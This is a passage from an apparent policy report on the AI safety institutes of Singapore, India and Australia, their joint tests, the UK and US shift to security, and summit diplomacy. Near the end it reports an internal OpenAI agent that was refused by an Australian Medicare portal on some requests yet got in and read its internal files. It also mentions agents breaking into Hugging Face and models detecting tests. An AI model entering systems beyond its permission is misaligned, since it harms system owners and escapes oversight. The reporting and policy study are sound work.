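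Members have also written shorter pieces on the open questions. Singapore's covers how to test a complete AI product and not just the model inside it, which suits its work with companies. In its piece, Canada argues for openness about methods but for keeping some material private, including test questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

### Agreements between pairs of institutes

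Singapore has agreements with Britain and the EU, both from November 2024. A memorandum of cooperation with Britain covers joint research, testing and information exchange between the two institutes. An administrative arrangement with the European Commission's AI Office has a similar scope and also mentions standards. Such agreements are rarely binding. The AI Office can legally require developers to provide information, but it would probably have to keep what it learned confidential, so Singapore is unlikely to benefit much from this power.

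The link with the United States seems looser. IMDA says its institute is "in discussions" with its American and British counterparts to run joint research, share good practice and train specialists. The two countries had already worked together on the pilot.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute's separate tests with Japan, Canada and South Korea have produced more visible results than the agreements. The tests dealt with translation, AI graders and data leaks, problems that the network's exercises had exposed. It is also quicker for two teams to agree on a method than for ten.

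Australia signed agreements with the British and Canadian institutes in May 2026, a few weeks before its own institute opened. Charlton said the agreements give Australia access to shared testing methods, expertise and intelligence on the risks of advanced AI, and that the experience of Britain's first years would "flow directly" into the new institute. Staff exchanges could be the most useful part of the British agreement. Britain already gives away its testing software, Inspect, but only people who have used it on difficult models can explain why a test went wrong. Britain probably can't pass on what a developer shares with it in confidence, so Australia is more likely to get testing methods from Britain than early warnings about particular models.

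Australia's agreement with Canada is between institutes with similar budgets, and Australia may have as much to teach as to learn. Australia ran models in both of the later exercises. Canada translated, graded and analysed answers, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran a model in either. They caution that the missing record doesn't prove that Canada lacks the ability, and that it may have chosen to specialise.

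### Who learns from a joint test

Adan and colleagues distinguish control over a test's design, meaning what to test and how to score it, from control over the computers and access to models. Singapore had both in all three exercises. It ran the main language and agent tests on its own software, Moonshot, and wrote the graders' instructions. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran and scored them, so Kenya's staff may not have learned to run such a test themselves.

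Australia falls in between. It led none of the exercises, but it ran tests in two and, by Adan and colleagues' estimate, had 14 named contributors to the third, more than any other member. This was good practice for a country without an institute, but many of those people work outside the new unit in Canberra. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* credits CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, and two small companies, Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. The government can hire them again, but their experience doesn't automatically pass to the unit's staff.

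The joint work adds tests in languages that the big institutes would hardly have covered. The second exercise's prompts are free to download, so a company releasing a model in Malaysia or Kenya can use them without joining anything. It is unclear whether any developer has changed a model because of the results. Because the results don't show which model was which, customers also can't put pressure on the developer of the worse one.

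Joint tests could raise a small institute's chance of finding a flaw (F in the earlier model), because its staff learn from the mistakes of better-funded teams, but they do not improve its chance of getting a model before release (R). None of the three reports describes access to an unreleased model, and outside the cyber halves the tests covered everyday harms or school-level skills. In Singapore's edition of the second exercise's summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes named chemical and biological capabilities among the areas where reliable testing matters most, though no published exercise has tested either. The edition for the Paris summit, dated a day later, mentions only cybersecurity.

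### The argument that method comes first

Members would say this criticism misunderstands the purpose. The Australian department described the third exercise as about "improving testing methods, not ranking models", and Seah and colleagues also treat the results as secondary. There is a strong case for this approach. If three expert teams can get different scores on primary-school maths, no government should rely on another's finding about pathogens until each knows how the other tests. Harmless subjects are also sensible for practice because mistakes do little harm and members can show one another everything, whereas ten governments can't safely share questions that would help someone make a weapon.

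The argument was convincing for the pilot, but it becomes weaker each year. The network took 20 months to get from the pilot to its first guidance, which covers only the simplest kind of test. By October 2026, it had not published a new joint exercise for 15 months. At the five-month doubling time assumed earlier, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete alone grew eightfold in those 15 months. Methods developed on agents that struggled with fake office software may not work on agents that can break into a company.

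A smaller group of Britain, the United States and Australia could move faster on the dangerous subjects, because they already share secrets in other fields and their staff can get security clearances. Each could test the same open-weight model on biology with its own private questions, and they could compare only the scores and the methods. Singapore's university centre would find it harder to take part.

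India could do useful work without waiting for an invitation. The Telugu prompts from the second exercise are public, so native speakers at an Indian university could correct the translations, regrade the answers and publish a better grader. This would cost very little and give the network a reason to want India as a member.

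## The American and British turn from safety to security

The British government removed "safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the American government did the same in June. In December, the members of the network that India would be joining dropped the word from its name too. Singapore, India and Australia all followed the British and American example when they created their institutes, so a change in the British or American institute's purpose could affect what they test, whom they work with and which models they can access.

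### From Paris to Munich to Washington

The AI Action Summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. About 60 governments, including those of Singapore, India and Australia, signed its closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for different reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The British government complained that the statement contained too little on national security and on how global governance would work in practice.

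Three days later Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) lists the government's priority risks as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, and was to assess frontier models with the defence ministry's science laboratory. The new name did not mark a turn against the industry, since Kyle announced a deal with Anthropic on using AI in public services the same day.

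Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, went further on 3 June. He turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).

hey.paris suspects that the members renamed the network in December to keep the Americans on board. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since CAISI had lost the word itself six months earlier.

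### What the mission texts dropped, added and kept

| Body | Earlier purpose | Dropped | Added | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute (February 2025) | Study all AI risks, from bias and misinformation to loss of control | Bias and freedom of speech | Criminal misuse; closer work with defence scientists | Weapons, cyber, and risks from the models themselves |
| American centre (June 2025) | Reduce risks to national security, public safety and individual rights | "Safety"; individual rights | Assessing rival countries' models; resisting foreign regulation; "dominance" in standards | Voluntary agreements; tests on cyber, biology and chemical weapons |
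| The network (December 2025) | Advance AI safety | "Safety" and "institutes" | Britain as coordinator; more stress on the science of measurement | All ten members; voluntary cooperation on testing |

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had concentrated on security from the start. They were mostly right. In a letter to a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) said that other parts of his department would deal with bias, and repeated a warning that risks might come from the models as well as from malicious people. Three months later the institute published a research agenda. Charlton's list of its priorities included cyber misuse, dual-use science, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. Research on autonomous systems relates to loss of control, and the last two subjects go well beyond security in the ordinary sense.

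Outsiders read more into the change. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called it a significant departure from the original mandate. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* told Asian officials much the same. AI Now, an American research institute critical of the big technology companies, thought the partnership with defence scientists showed a government turning to the military use of frontier models, whose security flaws could endanger the country. That concern is reasonable, because testers may find it harder to criticise a product their colleagues want to use. But the institute kept trying to break developers' safeguards after the change, and in 2026 it published results that embarrassed both OpenAI and Anthropic, so eWeek's headline now looks inaccurate.

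People also disagreed about the American change. Carvao (2025), a commentator at Harvard, saw the new name as marking a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and competition. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He wrote it for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the government to keep testing models.

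CAISI's mission text supports both views to some extent. CAISI still tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements, but the text limits it to "demonstrable risks". That category fits a model that writes working attack code much better than it fits one that might one day escape control. The text mentions covert, malicious behaviour only in connection with adversaries' systems, but a year later agents from OpenAI, an American company, broke into Hugging Face.

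By March 2026 the evidence favoured Carvao's reading. NIST (2026), the standards agency that houses CAISI, gave it five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Weapons and loss of control do not appear by name.

### The White House takes hold of the American centre

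The administration hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Lutnick had meanwhile asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help him manage the centre. In October the White House planned to bring in three of the centre's senior staff, who would report to Kratsios and Cairncross (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*).

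Critics told ABC News that politicians might now alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, both of which it probably needs.

CAISI's access to models improved in these months. By June 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, and it had renegotiated its older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

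But the president gave the most sensitive testing to somebody else. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, sets up a classified process for measuring the cyber skills of AI models, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process has three steps:

- Officials from the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cyber defence agency CISA develop the tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They consult NIST, among others.
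- The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting several officials. The order does not name anyone from NIST among them.
- The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval, and it doesn't mention CAISI. According to CNA, the centre has some role in testing before release, but nobody outside can tell how large it is. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House completed the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by 10 September. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges who meets it, so no outside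 expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that research centres with existing defence contracts check the tests.

In late September, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*, the order for now uses the new term for the same technologies that the law already calls AI. In November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed the centre's six tasks from June 2025 in nearly identical words, with "SI" in place of "AI".

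The administration has not publicly given CAISSI a role in the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies promised internal evaluations, outside audits and oversight by their boards, but by early November the administration had not explained how it would check compliance. The accord seems to leave the auditing to outside firms, although checking compliance looks like a natural job for CAISSI, the government's only specialist AI testers.

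Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the new federal lead on AI. On 4 October Trump put him in charge of a Super Intelligence Force whose members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the defence department's research chief, according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Trump named nobody from the Commerce Department. The force has 120 days, until early 2027, to make recommendations on matters such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and how companies report breaches. Clayton calls AI a national security issue and opposes a pause in its development.

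CAISSI also publishes less than it did. In August members of Congress asked why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. ABC News described it in November as no longer publishing its research, though by mid-November NIST was announcing new CAISSI guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of models. That subject is closely related to loss of control, and the guidance may be a response to the summer's break-ins. The individual assessments that NIST displays are of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. These are still useful to smaller institutes because both models have open weights, so a team in Singapore or Delhi can rerun the tests and check whether American rivalry with China has biased the results.

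A June draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would write the American body into law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to hey.paris, the original institute collapsed because it depended on the executive, and Australia should give its own institute a statute before a change of government. The institutes in Australia, India and Singapore all depend on the executive and have no statute.

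### What reached Singapore, India and Australia

Shared test methods seem to have survived best, and so far the smaller institutes have lost more in leadership than in tools. Britain still gives away its Inspect software, and the network ran its largest test of AI agents in July 2025, after Britain and the United States had renamed their institutes. But the Americans, who helped lead the 2024 pilot, did not lead either of the two later exercises, and Singapore took on a larger role.

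The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has narrowed its agenda. In 2024 it described its members as technical organisations that aimed to advance AI safety. Its later statements are about measuring capabilities and building trust, and its 2026 guidance is about running automated benchmarks properly. Members pledged money for work on synthetic content at the launch, but the joint exercises never covered it, and India now funds its deepfake projects by itself.

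The change may have influenced what Singapore tests. IMDA tested for cultural bias in its 2024 challenge and for data leaks in 2026, and a data leak is a security problem as much as an everyday harm. But IMDA had its own reason, which was to test the apps people use, and its officials haven't said they were following Britain. India changed less, and still included gender bias in its second round of projects eight months after Britain dropped bias. It had invited proposals for that round before the British change, though, so this shows only that the government saw no need to start the round again.

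None of the three institutes relies on Britain or the United States for its core budget, so the change did not cost them money, but they can still lose people and advice. Britain now provides more of both, at least to Australia under their May 2026 agreement. A similar arrangement is harder to make with the American centre, which has had no permanent head since July.

The clearest damage is to model access. Under Trump's order, the American government may see a model up to 30 days before the first trusted partners do, and the government helps choose those partners. The Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no public criteria for choosing them. A foreign institute therefore needs the goodwill of both a company and the White House, as Britain found in September. Singapore, India and Australia had no known early access, so they could lose only the prospect of it.

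The word "safety" has done the three governments very little harm. India announced its institute two weeks before the British change and kept the name, as Singapore did. Australia chose it in November 2025, after Britain and the United States had dropped it. Eight months later Charlton defended the choice, calling safety "the enabler" of AI and not a brake. The name has evidently not deterred American companies, which have signed agreements with Singapore and Australia. India and Singapore have still followed the British and American shift in part. India called the summit it hosted in February 2026 the AI Impact Summit, and Singapore's ministers prefer to talk about trust.

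### A lost patron or a division of labour

One reading is that the small institutes lost the United States as their patron. It hosted the network's launch, and seven months later it gave its own centre the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is awkward for Australia, because its planned law would require frontier companies to allow independent evaluation, and its institute is in the same network as officials instructed to resist rules they consider excessive. The NSA will keep its test results secret from nearly everyone. The network has not published a joint exercise since July 2025.

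The opposite reading is that the larger bodies now focus more on catastrophic risks and have left the smaller ones a sensible share of the work. Britain's institute has more money than before, coordinates the network, and still studies weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control. It has stopped working on bias, a gap partly filled by Singapore's tests in Asian languages and India's grants.

Nobody agreed on the division of work that the second reading describes. Singapore and India were both working on everyday harms in 2024, before the larger institutes changed course. Australia doesn't fit the division at all, because its job advertisements covered chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, loss of control, and threats to the integrity of information, according to hey.paris. Charlton wants policy to consider both everyday and frontier risks "without letting either one crowd out the other".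 That is an admirable aim for a government, but it means a small team is taking on both kinds of risk, even though Britain, with far more money, chose between them.

A division of labour also works only if the institutes that study catastrophic risks tell the others what they find. The British government told Parliament in February 2025 that it would share the institute's research with "our allies", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). Australia is clearly an ally, Singapore is a long-standing defence partner, and India is neither an ally nor a member of the network.

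The hopeful reading fits Britain fairly well, and the gloomy one fits the United States. The United States probably matters more, because most frontier models are American and Britain needs American consent to see some of them early. Britain could still help the other countries a good deal with little difficulty. Once a model is on sale, the British institute could send every partner, including India, a short notice if the model passes a set level of skill in biology or hacking, leaving out the test questions and answers. The developer would have few secrets left to protect, and a minister in Delhi or Singapore could warn hospitals and banks the same day.

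## Diplomatic standing as a reason to have an institute

The British government is more likely to tell a minister in India or Singapore about a dangerous model if the minister's officials already know the British testers. That is a good reason to have an institute, even one that finds few dangers itself. A more suspicious view is that middle powers such as Australia and emerging ones such as India have institutes mainly because they want standing in international AI talks, and an institute is a cheap way to get it.

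Hardly anyone argues outright that the three institutes exist for diplomatic standing. Amba Kak, co-executive director of AI Now, comes fairly close. She dismissed the declaration from India's AI summit in February 2026 as "another round of generic voluntary promises", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). But she was criticising a summit, and her complaint may not apply to an institute. People who favour institutes come closer, though they see diplomatic standing as a point in an institute's favour. Chaudhuri's case for an Indian institute is partly about influence over global standards. Charlton told the Sydney forum in July that Australia would help shape global rules by working with middle powers and "being at the forefront of multilateral forums".

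Anyone can test the suspicion that governments set up these institutes mainly for diplomatic standing. If it is right, we would expect ministers to announce institutes around summits, spend more on meetings than on tests, talk mostly about leadership, and let the work slow between summits.

### How the predictions fare

| Prediction | Singapore | India | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced around a summit | Yes, one day after the Seoul leaders' declaration | Yes, 12 days before Modi co-chaired the Paris summit | No, but ministers cited a promise made in Seoul |
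| More money for meetings than tests | No public figures | No, on paper; safety money goes to research | No public figures |
| Official texts stress leadership | Less than the others | Yes | Yes, alongside testing |
| Little activity between summits | No | Partly; research continues without a working institute | No |

Singapore and India fit the prediction about timing. Vaishnaw announced India's institute on 30 January 2025, and Narendra Modi called in Paris on 11 February for AI governance that would give the Global South access to the technology, according to Hindustan Times' *At AI Action Summit in Paris, PM Modi pitches for global framework*. Rough arithmetic suggests that this was not luck. Four AI summits took place between November 2023 and February 2026, and the two weeks on either side of each cover about 115 of the roughly 850 days in that period, or 14%. If the three governments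 had picked their dates at random, the chance of two or more landing in those windows would have been about one in 20. This calculation slightly overstates the support for the prediction, because anyone who already knows the dates can choose a window that fits them.

The timing of these announcements is weak evidence about motives, since ministers who sincerely want an institute also use summits as deadlines. India had consulted experts by December 2024, and Vaishnaw made his announcement at a press event about building an Indian AI model, so the Paris summit may have had little to do with it. Australia announced its institute nearly three months before the New Delhi summit and a week before its National AI Plan. Charlton said the government was delivering on a commitment it had made in Seoul, but the signatories to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety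 Science* (UK government, 2024) only "commend" the work of creating institutes. Diplomacy gave Australia a reason to have an institute, but evidently not an urgent one, since the announcement came 18 months after Seoul.

The prediction about money can't be checked properly because none of the three governments publishes what its institute spends on meetings. India's safety budget pays for research projects, which counts against the prediction. A sceptic has better evidence outside that budget. The Indian government held a five-day summit for tens of thousands of people in February 2026, and in May it was still advertising for someone to run the institute.

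Official language fits the prediction in two of the three countries. Ayres said the institute would work with its foreign counterparts so that Australia was "leading developing global norms". IndiaAI titled its announcement *India Takes the Lead*, and The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) said the summit made India "a key convenor in shaping the global AI agenda". Singapore's ministers talk more about trust, although their government has the strongest claim to have convened anything useful. But talk of leadership is weak evidence, because it commits a government to nothing and nearly every government does it. Charlton also told the July forum that Australia was building "a national testing capability" and not a think tank, which is easier to check.

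The prediction that institutes go quiet between summits has the least support. Singapore published its agent tests with South Korea in June 2026, four months after one summit and many months before the next, due in Geneva in 2027. Australia's institute opened the same month and published its first report in August. India's case is odd because it had no institute to show its guests at the February 2026 summit, and a government that wanted one for show would surely have had it ready.

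The suspicious view therefore explains how the institutes began better than it explains what two of them did later. It fits India's institute best, but only because so little of that institute exists.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on which safety research the world most needs. The resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), lists contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Staff of the British, Japanese, South Korean and French institutes took part, as did the EU's AI Office and Lam Kwok Yan of Singapore's institute. The list includes nobody from the American centre.

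The contributors sorted the research into three areas:

- Risk assessment is about measuring how severe and how likely a harm is. It includes secure ways for outsiders to examine a model without anyone stealing it.
- Development is about specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying the result.
- Control is about monitoring systems after release and intervening when they misbehave.

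The document's most useful idea is what its contributors call areas of mutual interest. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards, and the contributors think AI rivals could do the same with, for example, risk thresholds. A company gives up little by agreeing on a threshold, and every company suffers if one of them causes a disaster.

The planning committee drafted the text from existing research agendas, including those of the UK institute, OpenAI and Anthropic, so few of its ideas are new. It is interesting mainly for who agreed to it. But the contributors agreed as individuals, so a Tsinghua professor's support does not commit the university or the Chinese government. They also left out AI policy, which probably made agreement easier.

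So far the clearest use of the Consensus has been a second edition. More than 100 people from 13 countries met on 18 and 19 May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made societal resilience a fourth area because incidents were getting past the other three. This area includes patching software in power stations faster and screening orders for synthetic DNA. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving an agent no more access than its task needs. Chinese companies were better represented this time, with contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Contributors also included an official from India's IT ministry and Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, one of the hosts of India's project on farming advice.

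The 2026 edition deals with catastrophic risks far more directly than Singapore's own tests do. The contributors think a major biological attack with AI's help may be possible within months or years. They want studies of how much a model adds to an attacker's abilities, and tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested. They also want hardware that would let a company, or even a state, prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. Such hardware might matter to the United States and China, which have little reason to trust each other. Singapore's testers have done nothing on biological weapons, so the country contributes to the subject mainly by hosting outside experts.

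It is much less clear whether the document has influenced anybody. There is no public sign that a funder has paid for a project, or that a developer has changed a test, because of the 2025 text. The 2026 contributors explain part of the problem when they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better ones are "not enough without stronger incentives and accountability mechanisms". IMDA can organise a conference, but it can't create those incentives or mechanisms for developers such as OpenAI or Alibaba.

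The conference also takes up staff time. The 2026 edition lists ten IMDA officials as steering committee members, writers, secretariat staff or contributors, and nobody under the name of the Singapore AI Safety Institute. IMDA still ran its 2026 red-teaming challenge, so organising the conference doesn't seem to have displaced testing.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley Park and the first in a developing country. According to The Week, the earlier summits put significant emphasis on frontier risks and safety guardrails, and India widened the subject to economic growth, inclusion and sustainability. The opening lines of the summit's declaration include a motto that means welfare and happiness for all (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026).

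The Indian government delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures. Eighty-six countries and two international organisations signed, including the United States and China, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Later endorsements brought the total to 91, according to Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

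The signatories promised nothing concrete. On dangers, they agreed that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". Ministers in Seoul had been more specific in May 2024. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 countries and the EU, including India, Singapore and Australia, agreed then that severe risks could come from models that help terrorists and other non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons. China did not sign in Seoul. The number of signatories roughly tripled between the two summits, probably in part because the text became vaguer.

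The United States signed after refusing to in Paris a year earlier, so India could fairly claim to have brought it back. But on the Friday of the summit the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Kak took the wide support as proof that the declaration was "AI-industry approved". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns for AI safety and helped to plan both editions of the Singapore Consensus, called the commitments "not completely inconsequential" and wanted countries to pass binding laws that build on them. His hope is reasonable, but governments would have to write those laws, and the Indian government is still working on its own consultation paper.

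Companies separately made the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted among the summit's tangible outputs. The two commitments are voluntary, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. One is about understanding how people use AI in practice, and the other is about testing models in more languages and settings. Neither has much to do with weapons or loss of control. There is no public sign of any company reporting on its progress. India's institute would be the obvious body to ask for such reports if it had a director and testers.

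India also made a more conventional diplomatic gain on the sidelines by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supply chains for computer chips and counter China's AI efforts.

### The September call

The summer's break-ins by AI agents gave diplomats a more urgent subject. On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint statement at the United Nations. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) contains the full text and the signatories' names. The 22 signatories at the launch came from 20 countries and the European Commission, and included Anthony Albanese for Australia and Lawrence Wong for Singapore.

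The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

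The first request is oddly worded because the leaders addressed it to companies. A test is only mandatory if someone other than the company can insist on it, and several of the signatories could have passed a law. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement isn't binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, warned of time-consuming sham solutions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that a global agreement would take years, and that European and American authorities could use existing laws, including those against hacking, to hold developers liable. He is probably right about how long an agreement would take, but his remedy is less useful to a country as small as Singapore.

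India had not signed the call for global regulation by 24 September, and neither had the United States, China, Britain or France, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). The statement remains open, but there is no sign that India has joined since. The Indian foreign minister, S Jaishankar, spoke to other countries of the Global South that week and wanted to make sure "that our concerns do not get deprioritised", as Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* reported. The leaders who signed the call had partly addressed that worry by asking for access for every region and warning against widening the gap between countries. ChannelNews suggests that some absent governments would rather launch their own text than sign somebody else's. That is a guess, but it would fit India, which had collected 91 endorsements for a text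 of its own.

The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Wong gave a practical reason for signing, saying that the risks cross borders and so the safeguards need international cooperation. The newspaper wrongly called Singapore the only Asian country involved. Bahrain, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates are also on the list, but no other country in East or South-East Asia signed at the launch.

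Australia's motives were more mixed. Information Age's *Albanese backs global push for tighter AI safeguards* reports that Albanese went to New York to campaign for a seat on the UN Security Council. He also urged the United States and China to agree on a pact like the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. India has never signed that treaty, so the comparison may not appeal to its government. Pearlman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* that the government "seized on" the OpenAI breach to strengthen its case for joining the call, while experts at home wanted more money and staff for the institute. This is the best evidence for the suspicious view in any of the three countries, but a government that only wanted recognition probably would not have gone on to plan a regulator with penalties.

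The call also shows that a government can have standing without an institute. Finland and Norway launched the statement, though neither belongs to the network of institutes in its own right. India got 91 endorsements with no institute operating. Presidents and prime ministers are invited to summits because of the countries they lead, so a government that wanted only to be seen there would not need to hire testers. Institutes matter more in technical talks, such as those that design the joint tests.

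### The case for a trusted host

Diplomatic standing could plausibly reduce AI risk. Two rival countries may each want to slow down or test more carefully, but neither will propose it first for fear of looking weak. A third country that both trust can invite their scientists, keep the discussion technical, and let each side learn what the other would accept. The scientists then advise their governments, which can adopt a common test or threshold without either having asked for it.

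Singapore is the strongest candidate for this role, and the two lists of contributors show that American and Chinese experts will come if invited. A small institute adds little by repeating a larger one's tests, but hosting talks may let a small state offer something London and Washington can't, because both are parties to the argument. A conference costs much less than a testing team, so even a small chance of influencing Washington or Beijing might justify the money better than another round of benchmarks.

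The argument works much less well for Australia, which is an American ally. India got both great powers to sign its declaration, but at the same summit it joined a group aimed at China. Singapore now has the same problem. On 15 November 2026 it signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United States, Australia, India and six other members of Pax Silica, promising to treat AI supply chains as a "shared endeavour", according to Business Standard's *India, US, 8 other nations sign declaration to safeguard AI supply chains* (2026). Chinese researchers came to Singapore in May, before it signed, and their attendance at the next conference, if there is one, will show whether they object.

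Great powers can also talk without a host. Senior American and Chinese leaders met on 20 September, the day before the Finns and Norwegians launched their call, and pledged further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reported. A small country is probably most useful before governments start discussing a subject, when their scientists can already discuss it.

### Looking for a change in conduct

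Showing that convening works would require a documented change that came after the meeting and is hard to explain by a new law, a scandal or pressure from customers. For example, a developer might revise its risk threshold and cite the Singapore text as the reason. An American and a Chinese laboratory might publish results on a test that their staff had agreed on at the conference, or a great power might report an incident through a channel that a smaller state had proposed.

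Nothing like this seems to have happened yet. Washington changed its position on signing in New Delhi, but Kratsios's remark makes it hard to believe that its policy changed. The companion report from Singapore draws on what leading developers already do with their agents, so the companies influenced the report, not the other way round. Less careful companies might learn from it, which would be useful, but nobody has named one that has.

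The Paris Call for AI safety and security, which Emmanuel Macron organised on 9 November 2026, is the closest thing to a result. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the seven companies that took part. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the developers promised to disclose known risks and provide ways to shut their models down, and that non-sensitive test results are to go into a public directory. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories name the September call as part of the groundwork, so Singapore and Australia can claim a small share of the credit.

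The share of credit is very small. The signatories also credit the Seoul commitments, the G7 and a Security Council meeting, and France did the convening. The companies had their own reasons to look responsible after the summer's break-ins. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the agreement lacks teeth. The French presidency's announcement contained no timetable or sanctions, and the shutdown mechanism is so far only a promise.

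The pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents that Wong proposed in October would be Singapore's own experiment. If an American and a Chinese company both reported a near miss to it, that would be a change in conduct, and it would be hard to credit anyone but Singapore.

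## The OpenAI breach in Australia and the plan for a regulator

Australia already had a case that shows why a government might want the kind of incident reporting Wong proposed. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health website without permission. The government learned of it twelve weeks later, from an email OpenAI sent to a public inbox. In November ministers announced a plan for a regulator that could penalise AI companies. Neither Singapore nor India has such a regulator.

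### Ninety-seven days

Between 4 and 5 am Canberra time on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. Some accounts give the date as 18 June, probably because it was still that day in the United States. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests, but the agent still got in.

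OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. The agent had also retrieved health statistics. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. The government began a forensic investigation with help from the Australian Signals Directorate.

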